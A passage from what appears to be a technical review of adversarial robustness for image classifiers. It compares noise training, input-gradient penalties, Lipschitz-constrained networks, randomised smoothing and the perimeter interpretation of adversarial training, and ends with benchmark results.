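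*Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) obtains a squared penalty by subtracting $\|h\|^2/2\delta$ from the gain, where $\delta$ is a constant, instead of fixing a limit on the size of the change $h$. A change of size $s$ in the best direction then has a net gain of $s\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_* - s^2/2\delta$. This is largest at $s = \delta\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_*$, where it equals $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_*^2$. For $\ell_2$ attacks, this penalty has the same form as the one from random noise, and the important difference is the weight each puts on the gradient.

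### Why random noise is so weak

Consider a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 input values, and a score whose gradient has length 10. The worst change of length 0.5 moves the score by $0.5\times10 = 5$. A random change of the same length spreads over 3,072 perpendicular directions, only one of which is the gradient's. On average that direction gets 1/3,072 of the squared length, so the typical shift in the score is

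$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{3072}} \approx 0.09 .$$

Random noise would need a length of about 28 to shift the score by 5. That is a typical change of 0.5 in each colour value on the 0-to-1 scale, which would ruin the picture. The adversarial change averages 0.009 per value, or little more than two 8-bit steps.

The ratio is $d$ for the penalty, instead of $\sqrt d$, because the penalty uses the squared gradient. Noise of length 0.5 has $\eta \approx 0.009$, so Bishop's penalty adds about 0.008 to the squared loss. An attacker who changes the input by the same length adds at least $5^2 = 25$, which is 3,072 times as much. Training with noise therefore penalises the right quantity, but far too lightly to stop that attacker.

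The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues makes the $\sqrt d$ gap precise for linear classifiers. They measure noise tolerance as the greatest perturbation length at which at most a given share of random directions flips the label. With a share of 1% and 784 input dimensions, the theorem puts the average tolerance between 8.6 and 19 times the average margin. On handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled to length 1, a linear support vector machine had an average margin of 0.08 and a noise tolerance of 0.97, a ratio of 12. The ratio was 10 or 11 for versions with quadratic and cubic kernels, so the gap also occurs with nonlinear scores.

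Testing a classifier with random noise can therefore make it seem more robust than it is. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 categories, and also used a pretrained ImageNet network. They attacked each image along the gradient, then tried 2,000 random perturbations on every image for which the attack had worked.

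| | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Input values | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Images that the attack flipped | 90.0% | 94.2% |
| Of these, flipped by random noise up to 2 times as long | 0.2% | – |
| Up to 5 times as long | 2.6% | – |
| Up to 10 times as long | 40.6% | 2.5% |

They also prove that if the boundary near an input is flat, random noise up to $k$ times as long as the margin crosses it with probability at most $\tfrac12(1-1/k^2)^{d/2}$. For $k = 10$ and $d = 3{,}072$, this bound is about one in ten million, so 2,000 random tries should almost never succeed. But the tries succeeded for 41% of the CIFAR-10 images, so either the real boundaries curve or the attack often failed to find the smallest change that crosses them.

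In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sutton and colleagues, adding even large random perturbations during training did not significantly reduce the networks' susceptibility to attack either, and accuracy dropped a lot. By contrast, the MRI networks of Genzel and colleagues owed much of their robustness to training noise. The number of outputs probably explains the difference. Random noise in a scanner's readings contains some of every pattern that the network amplifies, and the resulting errors all appear in the reconstructed image and so add to the loss. A two-category classifier has a single score that changes steeply along one direction of the input, and random noise moves the input very little in that direction.

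### Penalising the gradient directly

A trainer who computes the gradient exactly can penalise it with any weight without adding heavy noise to the images. Drucker and LeCun did this in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence by adding $\lambda\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_2^2$ to the loss of small convolutional networks for MNIST, house numbers and printed letters. They chose the $\lambda$ that worked best against single-step attacks made for other networks, among the values that kept at least 97% of the usual accuracy.

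The penalised networks resisted such transferred attacks well. When the input changes exceeded the budget of 0.3 used for adversarial training, they generally outperformed adversarially trained networks. They seemed vulnerable to attacks made for them, but those attacks fooled all the other networks equally well and tended to change what a person would see. In a pilot study, 11 people judged that 16.4% of the MNIST digits altered to fool the penalised network looked most like the attacker's target, compared with 2.0% of those altered to fool an ordinary network. These results are weak evidence of robustness because the accuracy tests used only single-step attacks. The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch.

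Finlay and Oberman used stronger tests and a cheaper penalty. They replaced the exact gradient with the change in the loss over a short step of length $s$ along the gradient's direction $u$:

$$\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+su)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{s}\right)^2 .$$

This avoids differentiating a derivative and cut ImageNet training to 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The evaluation used four methods to attack 1,000 images, including one that does not use gradients, and counted the best result for each image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a version of the penalty designed for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

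| Training | No attack | 2/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Adversarial training with the smaller budget did better than the stronger penalty in every column except training time. But the penalty achieved most of the benefit in half the time and used the gradient only at unaltered images.

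Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) obtained the best result for this approach in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image network, on ImageNet with the first-order worst-case penalty for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which is the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient. The results under AutoAttack were as follows.

| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
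|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.8 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.9 |

A higher penalty weight raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by another 1.5 points. This is good evidence for a version of premise 4, because a penalty on the slope at natural images, without any perturbed examples, achieves more than 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Both methods lose about the same amount of ordinary accuracy.

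Earlier attempts on ImageNet had done much worse, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this largely to the activation function. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its slope is constant within each piece and jumps at the edges. The derivative of the penalty does not reflect these jumps, and gradient descent on the penalty can fail. They tested this on a ResNet-50 by replacing each ReLU with GeLU, a similar function without the sharp corner. Robust accuracy under the penalty rose from 6.8% to 30.0%, while under adversarial training it rose only from 31.6% to 32.6%. With the penalty, the ReLU network's accuracy on unaltered images had also fallen to 16.9%. The networks of Finlay and Oberman used ReLU too, but their short step may have helped by crossing some of the edges.

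The location of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the gradients of the scores to concentrate on the edges of objects in the image, without constraining their size, and robust accuracy at 4/255 was 35.0%. A plain smoothness penalty does not depend on which parts of an image a classifier uses, so regularisation theory would not have led to this remedy.

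### Penalising a few sensitive directions

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) presents a penalty that does not use input gradients. The output of a ReLU layer is its input plus a correction that raises negative values to zero. Without these corrections, the network would be a linear map plus a constant. The method passes each layer's correction through the remaining layers with their ReLUs removed, which gives one direction in the space of scores for each ReLU layer. During training, it adds a random multiple of each direction to the scores and penalises the network if this moves the scores away from the network's current prediction.

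Carrying the same corrections backwards gives the matching input directions. The MNIST network had seven of these, out of 784. Removing those seven from a set of adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing seven random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Most of the attack's success therefore depends on very few directions, which helps to explain why random noise does not have the same effect.

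Training took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 110.5 seconds for adversarial training with 40 attack steps. In the table, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.02 means a change whose $\ell_2$ norm is 2% of the image's.

| Budget (share of image length) | Ordinary | Few-directions penalty | Adversarial, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.075 | 88.4% | 94.9% | 96.6% |
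| 0.15 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 76.0% |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches adversarial training at small budgets. But an undefended network is almost as accurate at those budgets, so the match is not very informative. At larger budgets the method clearly helps, though less than adversarial training. They expected this gap because the method calculates its directions at the unaltered image. They tested it only on MNIST.

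### Where a local penalty fails

A gradient describes the loss at one point, and an attacker can move away from that point. Finlay and Oberman write the full bound as

$$\mathcal{L}(x+h) \le \mathcal{L}(x) + \|h\|\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \quad\text{for } \|h\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within the budget. A gradient penalty reduces the middle term and leaves $\omega$ uncontrolled. The score $1-100t^2$ is an extreme example. At $t=0$ its slope is exactly zero, so the penalty is zero too, but the decision boundary is only 0.1 away.

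The loss can also be nearly flat at an input close to the boundary when the score is linear. Suppose a training input at $x = 0.1$ has the label 1, and the score is $kx$ with $k > 0$. The boundary is at zero and the margin is 0.1, whatever the value of $k$. The slope of the logistic loss at that input has size $k/(1+e^{0.1k})$, which is 2.7 for $k=10$, 0.0045 for $k=100$ and about $4\times10^{-41}$ for $k=1000$. Training can therefore reduce the penalty almost to zero by increasing $k$, without moving the boundary.

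Researchers call this gradient masking, and it has made several defences seem more robust than they were. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw it with defensive distillation, which trains a network to imitate the output probabilities of another. The gradients of some distilled networks were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so the single-step attack left the images unchanged and the networks appeared robust. Perturbations made for other networks fooled them easily. Finlay and Oberman therefore included an attack that works without gradients. The gradient attack found the shortest perturbation on most images, but on a significant portion one of the other three attacks found a shorter one.

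Testing with more attacks can't prove that none will succeed. Finlay and Oberman tried to turn their inequality into a guarantee by estimating $\omega$ from samples. For the CIFAR-10 network with $\lambda=1$, the estimated upper bound on the error under attacks of size 8/255 was 55.3%, but their own attacks raised the error to 58.7%. A guarantee needs a proven limit on how much the output can change anywhere in the ball of permitted inputs.

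### Lipschitz-constrained networks

Designers can build such a limit into the network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Designers often achieve this with orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Ehrhardt and colleagues describe an alternative based on differential equations. Points that flow downhill on a convex function never move further apart, so a layer that approximates a short step of this flow can also keep distances from increasing.

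Computing the safe radius derived earlier, $g/(2L)$, then requires only the score gap $g$, which comes from a single run of the network. Directly bounding the change in the difference between two scores gives a larger radius, $g/(\sqrt2\,L)$. With $L=1$, this certifies any input with a score gap above 0.2 against every $\ell_2$ change up to 36/255, a threshold researchers often use for these networks. Scaling up all the scores to widen the gap is impossible here, because it would break the limit on the Lipschitz constant.

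The guarantee holds for any attack up to a size of 36/255, but that limit is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of that size alters each colour value by about two thirds of one 8-bit step, and over a 224 by 224 image by less than a tenth of a step.

The constraint also lowers accuracy. As Johnson and Rim explain, multiplying the layers' constants gives the true Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next one stretches most, which generally doesn't happen. Constraining each layer separately therefore limits the functions the network can represent more than robustness requires.

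Larger networks and more data have reduced this drawback. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales Lipschitz-constrained networks to more than a billion parameters. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee at the stated budget) exceeds earlier results by 3% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 and by 8% at a budget of 1. Each figure comes from a separate model trained for that budget. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that artificially generated training images add up to 8% to certified accuracy. It also cites Prach and Lampert, who measured a gain of about 5% from each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set, so the amount of data needed for further gains grows quickly.

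### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier $f$, including one with no useful Lipschitz bound. It runs $f$ on many copies of the input, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and returns the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to this new classifier, not to $f$. Its answer is certifiably robust within some $\ell_2$ distance if the answer's probability $p$ under the noise is above one half, a condition that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits to Cohen and colleagues.

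The size of that distance follows from a worst-case argument:

1. Suppose an attacker moves the input by a length $r$. Among all classifiers with the same $p$ at the original input, the one whose $p$ falls fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move.
2. For that boundary, $p = \Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $m$ is the distance from the input to the boundary and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.
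3. The probability falls to one half when the input reaches the boundary, at $r = m$. So the answer cannot change for any

$$r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a probability of 0.6 gives a certified radius of 0.13, and 0.99 gives 1.16. By the same argument, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ as a function of the input has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. Smoothing therefore also limits the slope, but through averaging rather than the design of the layers.

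Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples and accepts a small chance of a false certificate. Suppose that chance is 0.1% and the network gives every sample the same class. With $\sigma = 0.5$, 1,000 samples give a certified radius of about 1.2, and 100,000 samples raise this only to about 1.9. According to Finlay and Oberman, certifying an input usually takes many tens of thousands of runs, compared with one for a Lipschitz-constrained network.

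Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension, because hardly any sample crosses the boundary. This holds for noise of fixed total length, but the noise in smoothing has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, and this growth with dimension offsets the $\sqrt d$ gap. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma=0.5$, the length is about 28. If a flat boundary lies 0.1 away, 42% of the noisy copies cross it, so $p = 0.58$ and the certified radius is exactly 0.1. A few thousand samples are enough to get close to that radius.

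The drawback of smoothing is that $f$ has to classify very noisy images. One solution is to train $f$ on noisy images, so noise training is still useful as preparation for smoothing. Another is to remove the noise before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports that ready-made diffusion models remove noise well enough to achieve state-of-the-art results.

An $\ell_2$ radius of 1 still covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. This is about four and a half 8-bit steps for CIFAR-10 but less than one step for a 224 by 224 image.

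*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula and is almost ten times faster. Its reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.0% at an $\ell_1$ radius of 3, where the changes to all the colour values add up to at most 3. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. But the formula treats the network as linear around each input, so it ignores curvature, as a gradient penalty does. Without a proven limit on the formula's error, the 81.0% is an estimate of robustness rather than a guarantee.

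## Adversarial training as a penalty on the decision boundary

A gradient penalty describes an attack only to first order. For the 0–1 loss, which counts wrong labels, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2022) prove in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* that adversarial training exactly equals ordinary training plus a penalty on the decision boundary, however large the allowed perturbations are.

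### Counting the inputs an attacker can flip

Take two classes, 0 and 1, and let $A$ be the set of inputs that the classifier labels 1. Write $p_0(x)$ and $p_1(x)$ for the densities of class-0 and class-1 inputs, scaled so that together they have a total mass of 1. The ordinary risk, or error rate, is the class-0 mass inside $A$ plus the class-1 mass outside it:

$$R(A) = \int_A p_0\,dx + \int_{A^c} p_1\,dx .$$

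An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can make the classifier err on a class-0 input if some point of $A$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of it. That is true of inputs already in $A$, which the classifier gets wrong anyway, and of inputs outside $A$ but less than $\varepsilon$ away. The same holds for class 1 with inside and outside swapped. The risk under attack is therefore

$$R_\varepsilon(A) = R(A) + \int_{x\notin A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon} p_0\,dx \;+\; \int_{x\in A,\ \mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon} p_1\,dx .$$

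Together, the last two terms are the probability of drawing an input that the classifier gets right but that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. Bungert and colleagues write them as $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$. The argument works for any distance metric, and for both a finite training set and a whole population.

The notation "Per" stands for perimeter. If the boundary is smooth, the densities are continuous and $\varepsilon$ is a small Euclidean budget, each strip has an area of about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, so

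$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) \approx \varepsilon\int_{\partial A} (p_0+p_1)\,ds .$$

This is the length of the boundary, weighted more heavily where inputs are common. The exact version is nonlocal, meaning it depends on the densities within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, not only on the boundary itself.

The perimeter also has a counterpart for classifiers that return a number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1, with the loss $|u(x)-y|$. It is the average perimeter of the regions where $u \ge t$, taken over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. This average is a nonlocal form of total variation, the penalty used as a benchmark for MRI reconstruction. In a black-and-white picture, the total of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels is roughly the length of the edges. Bungert and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem, which combines this loss and penalty, is convex and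 that thresholding its solutions gives optimal classifiers for the original problem.

They also prove that an optimal classifier exists under some technical conditions, so adversarial training meets Hadamard's first condition in this setting. It may not meet the second, uniqueness, because several decision regions can be equally good, though there is always a smallest and a largest optimal region. When the budget is measured in Euclidean distance, at least one optimal classifier has a boundary without corners, even if the Bayes classifier's boundary is jagged.

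### When a small region disappears

A two-dimensional example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the densities of the two classes sum to 1 at every point in the plane. Inside a disc of radius $R$, class 1 has density 0.6 and class 0 has density 0.4, a difference of 0.2. Outside the disc, class 0 has the higher density. (These densities don't integrate to 1 over the plane, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) The Bayes classifier labels the disc 1 and everything else 0.

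With a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, is it worth keeping the disc? Labelling it 0 adds $0.2\pi R^2$ to the ordinary risk, but it removes a boundary of length $2\pi R$, which to first order saves $0.05 \times 2\pi R$. Erasing the disc therefore pays if

$$0.2\,\pi R^2 < 2\pi R\,\varepsilon, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad R < \frac{2\varepsilon}{0.2} = 0.5 .$$

| Radius | Ordinary risk added by erasing | Penalty saved by erasing | Better choice |
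|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 0.094 | Erase |
| 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.157 | Tie |
| 0.7 | 0.308 | 0.220 | Keep |

Keeping a smaller disc of radius $r$, with $0 < r < R$, never gives the lowest total. It changes the total by $0.1\pi r - 0.2\pi r^2$ compared with keeping no disc, and this change is always lowest at $r = 0$ or $r = R$. Other shapes do no better, because a disc has the shortest boundary for its area.

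The approximation is fairly good here. If class 0 leads by 0.2 everywhere outside the disc, a direct calculation over discs with the same centre gives a threshold radius of 0.545 instead of 0.5. Discs larger than this remain, but their radius shrinks by 0.05.

The threshold is inversely proportional to the lead. If the disc contained only class-1 inputs, the lead would be 1 and only discs with a radius below 0.1 would disappear. Adversarial training thus completely removes small regions where the evidence for the label is weak, whereas Tikhonov's filter shrinks weak patterns gradually. This all-or-nothing behaviour resembles the sharp cutoff that adversarial training produced in spectral reconstruction. Whether the removal helps depends on whether the region is, for example, a cluster of mislabelled examples or a rare but genuine kind of object.

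### What remains as the budget shrinks

With exact data, Tikhonov's method approaches the smallest-norm solution as $\alpha$ goes to zero. This is because dividing its objective by $\alpha$ gives $\|Ax-y\|^2/\alpha + \|x\|^2$, where the penalty on any nonzero misfit grows without bound.

Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, apply the same step to adversarial training and cite the work on Tikhonov regularisation from which they take it. They subtract the lowest possible risk and divide by $\varepsilon$:

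$$\frac{R(A) - \min_B R(B)}{\varepsilon} + \mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A) .$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the penalty on any excess risk becomes infinite, so in the limit adversarial training selects a Bayes classifier, and specifically one with the smallest weighted perimeter.

There is a choice of boundary only if the Bayes classifier is not unique. Suppose class 1 is more common on the left of a square, class 0 is more common on the right, and the two are equally common in a vertical band between them. Every boundary that runs from top to bottom within the band gives the same error rate, whether it is straight or zigzag. If the total density is uniform, the limit selects a straight vertical line because it is the shortest; a zigzag at 45 degrees is 41% longer. If the right half of the band has half the total density of the left half, the line lies in the right half, where the penalty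 is half as large. Nothing in ordinary training favours any of these boundaries, and Bungert and colleagues name such ties as a possible source of fragility.

The proof requires a condition that Bungert and Stinson call a source condition, after its counterpart in inverse problems. At least one Bayes classifier with minimal perimeter must have approximations whose nonlocal perimeters converge to its perimeter, while the volume on which they differ from it shrinks faster than $\varepsilon$. The condition holds if the classifier's boundary is smooth and the densities are continuous. In Tikhonov's theory for linear problems, a source condition is necessary only for a rate of convergence. Bungert and Stinson's proof needs one for convergence itself, and they leave open whether their stronger limit theorem holds without it.

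The limit is reassuring only if the Bayes classifier is robust. In the two-dimensional example of Ilyas and colleagues, the Bayes classifier is unique and has an accuracy of 9.0% under attack. Adversarial training would converge to it as the attack budget goes to zero. The budget in that example was 0.2, four times the standard deviation of the fragile coordinate, which is far too large for the limit to apply. Choosing a short boundary can fix fragility that comes from ties, but removing a predictive, fragile feature requires a budget large enough to make the feature useless.

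### How far the boundary moves

For a small but positive budget, the natural question is how far the robust boundary lies from the Bayes boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, answer it with the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point of one region to the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times

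- $\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners but no cusps (a Lipschitz boundary);
- $\varepsilon$ if the boundary is also smooth, with limited curvature.

The second condition applies to Euclidean budgets and has an equivalent for other norms. Both results assume that the densities are continuous, change at a limited rate near the boundary and have a positive sum everywhere. The lead of the more common class must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, which makes the Bayes classifier unique.

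The disc example suggests where the two rates come from. Suppose the total density is 1 and the lead at a distance $s$ from the Bayes boundary is $cs$. Near a sharp corner, a region of radius about $D$ has a lead of about $cD$. By the disc rule, adversarial training erases it if $D < 2\varepsilon/(cD)$, so it rounds the corner off to a depth of about

$$D \approx \sqrt{2\varepsilon/c} .$$

Along a smooth boundary with radius of curvature $R$, moving the boundary inwards saves a penalty of $\varepsilon/R$ for each unit of area swept. The move stops paying once the lead reaches that value, at a distance of

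$$s \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{cR} .$$

With $c = R = 1$, a budget of 0.05 moves the smooth boundary by about 0.05 and rounds the corner by about 0.3. Reducing the budget by a factor of 100 reduces the movement of the smooth boundary by the same factor, but the rounding of the corner by only a factor of 10. Morris and colleagues give examples indicating that neither rate can be improved in general.

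An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For MNIST, with $d = 784$, and a budget of 0.001, this is 0.99, compared with 0.03 for $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the new bounds, the dimension affects only the constant, which is proportional to $d$ in the smooth case. The disc rule also scales with $d$. The surface area of a $d$-dimensional ball of radius $R$ is $d/R$ times its volume, so the ball disappears below a radius of $d\varepsilon/0.2$.

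For a smooth boundary, the theorem also implies that robustness reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. The inputs that change label lie in a strip whose width is of order $\varepsilon$, and the more likely label's lead in probability within that strip is also of order $\varepsilon$, so the extra error is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Accuracy falls much more in practice, either because the perturbation budgets are too large for the theorem to apply or because training does not find the best robust classifier.

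### How much data the theorem needs

The dimension $d$ matters again when the data are finite. To guarantee the same rates from $n$ examples, Morris and colleagues require the typical gap between examples, about $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$, to be smaller than a constant times $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for the first rate and slightly smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ for the second. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ requires the following sample sizes.

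| Input values $d$ | Examples for the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ rate | Examples for the $\varepsilon$ rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,000 | 160,000 |
| 10 | $3\times10^{19}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| 784 | $10^{1530}$ | $10^{2040}$ |

These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Morris and colleagues hope that close to $\varepsilon^{-d}$ examples would be enough, about one in every ball of radius $\varepsilon$, which is still exponential in the dimension. Their result for finite data also assumes that both classes have at least some fixed density throughout the region. Photographs of cats and lorries do not meet this assumption, and Bungert and Stinson call a similar one unreasonable for classification because it would mean the classes are entirely mixed.

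The penalty in the formula for the risk under attack can be zero on a training set with gaps. In the disc example, erasing the disc lowers the risk under attack because class-0 inputs surround its boundary, but a training set may have no class-0 images nearby. If every class-0 training image is at least $2\varepsilon$ from every class-1 training image, then a region made of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the class-1 images has zero training error under attack. A classifier can then memorise every training image, including any with a wrong label, without incurring a penalty.

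Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found memorisation of this kind in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training. Under adversarial training, the network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images only after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, and its robust accuracy on test images began to fall rapidly at the same point. Its results on the 10,000 easiest images did not change, so the hard images are the likely cause. The effect grew with the budget, and removing hard images from the training set raised robust accuracy.

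A restriction on the classifier can replace some of the missing data. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a similar limit for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on $n$ examples. Their objective adds weight decay to the loss and the total-variation penalty, a combination that matches adversarial training exactly for the absolute loss and loosely for others. As the budget and the weight-decay parameter shrink together, and the network and training set grow, the trained networks approach a score function with the lowest possible risk. Among such functions, the limit minimises

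$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,(p_0+p_1)\,dx \;+\; \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

The first term of the limit is the average dual norm of the input gradient, and the second is a penalty on the weights. In the second term, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight penalty with which an infinitely wide network could represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is here the limiting ratio of the weight-decay parameter to the budget.

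This theorem only requires the budget to shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, up to a logarithmic factor, and more slowly than one over the square root of the network's width. A budget of $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.027 for 50,000 examples, would qualify. The dimension does not appear in the exponent, partly because Lunk and colleagues assume that some function with a finite $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ reaches the lowest risk. They prove convergence on average over the inputs, not at the worst point of the boundary. They also assume that training comes very close to the global minimum, which gradient descent may not do.

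The dual norm also affects the shape of the boundary. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the dual norm is the $\ell_1$ norm, which makes the penalty per unit of length 41% higher for a diagonal boundary in the plane than for one parallel to an axis. In many dimensions, the $\ell_1$ norm favours scores that depend on few input values at any one point. Lunk and colleagues use this to explain why the input gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers are concentrated on few pixels.

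### How this differs from Tikhonov regularisation

| | Tikhonov regularisation | Adversarial training with 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | An object $x$ | A region $A$ |
| Fit | Squared misfit to the data | Error rate |
| Penalty | $\alpha$ times a squared norm | $\varepsilon$ times a weighted perimeter |
| Limit as the parameter goes to zero | Smallest-norm solution | Bayes classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter |
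| Source of the parameter | The noise level | The attack the designer wants to resist |

Adversarial training parallels regularisation in general, but not Tikhonov's particular penalty. His penalty on slope, $\int|\nabla f|^2dx$, cannot apply to labels, because they jump from one value to another. Suppose a score climbs from 0 to 1 across a strip of width $w$. Its slope is $1/w$, so the squared slope integrates to $1/w$ per unit of boundary length, which goes to infinity as the strip narrows to a jump. Total variation integrates the slope itself, which gives 1 per unit of boundary length whatever the width. It can therefore penalise the length of a boundary while still allowing the jump that every classifier needs.

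Unlike a fixed norm such as $\|x\|^2$, the density weight makes the penalty depend on the data distribution. Parts of the boundary with no input within $\varepsilon$ contribute nothing, so widening a margin beyond the budget does not reduce the penalty. In the earlier example with training inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and the score $x_1 + c\,x_2$, a Tikhonov penalty brings $c$ to zero. Adversarial training with the 0–1 loss and a budget of 0.1 gives the same loss for all values of $c$ from about −9.9 to 9.9, because they all leave a margin of at least 0.1.

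The budget $\varepsilon$ also differs in meaning from Tikhonov's parameter. In an inverse problem, the parameter follows from the measured noise level, even when adversarial training serves as a convergent regularisation for reconstruction. A classifier's designer has no such measurement and instead chooses $\varepsilon$ according to which input changes should not affect the classification, so $\varepsilon$ doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The theory can describe how a given budget affects the boundary, but there is no equivalent of Morozov's discrepancy principle for choosing one.

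In standard adversarial training, $\varepsilon$ sets both the width of the strip and the weight of the penalty. Bungert and Stinson also consider setting the two separately. For example, halving the weight while keeping the width gives the average of the ordinary risk and the risk under attack, so a designer can accept some vulnerability to get fewer errors on unperturbed inputs.

### Current robust accuracy

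RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that, for most of them, the reported robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points too high.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones in July 2026. The most robust entry for each dataset and budget is listed below.

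| Dataset and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 ($\ell_2$) | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 ($\ell_\infty$) | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories. All four entries use MeanSparse, a method that Amini and colleagues published in 2024 to make already trained networks more robust. The leaderboard had no model newer than 2024, so these figures may be lower than what is now possible.

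The last column exaggerates how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, because the best undefended models have different designs and often more training data. Compared with an undefended network of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. With the $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it was 3.5 points. The perimeter formula suggests a smaller loss there, since the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows changes up to 1.74 in length and so covers a much wider strip. The loss has also fallen over time. On ImageNet, the average ordinary accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024.

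### The cost of training

Adversarial training is slow because each attack step requires another pass through the network and back.

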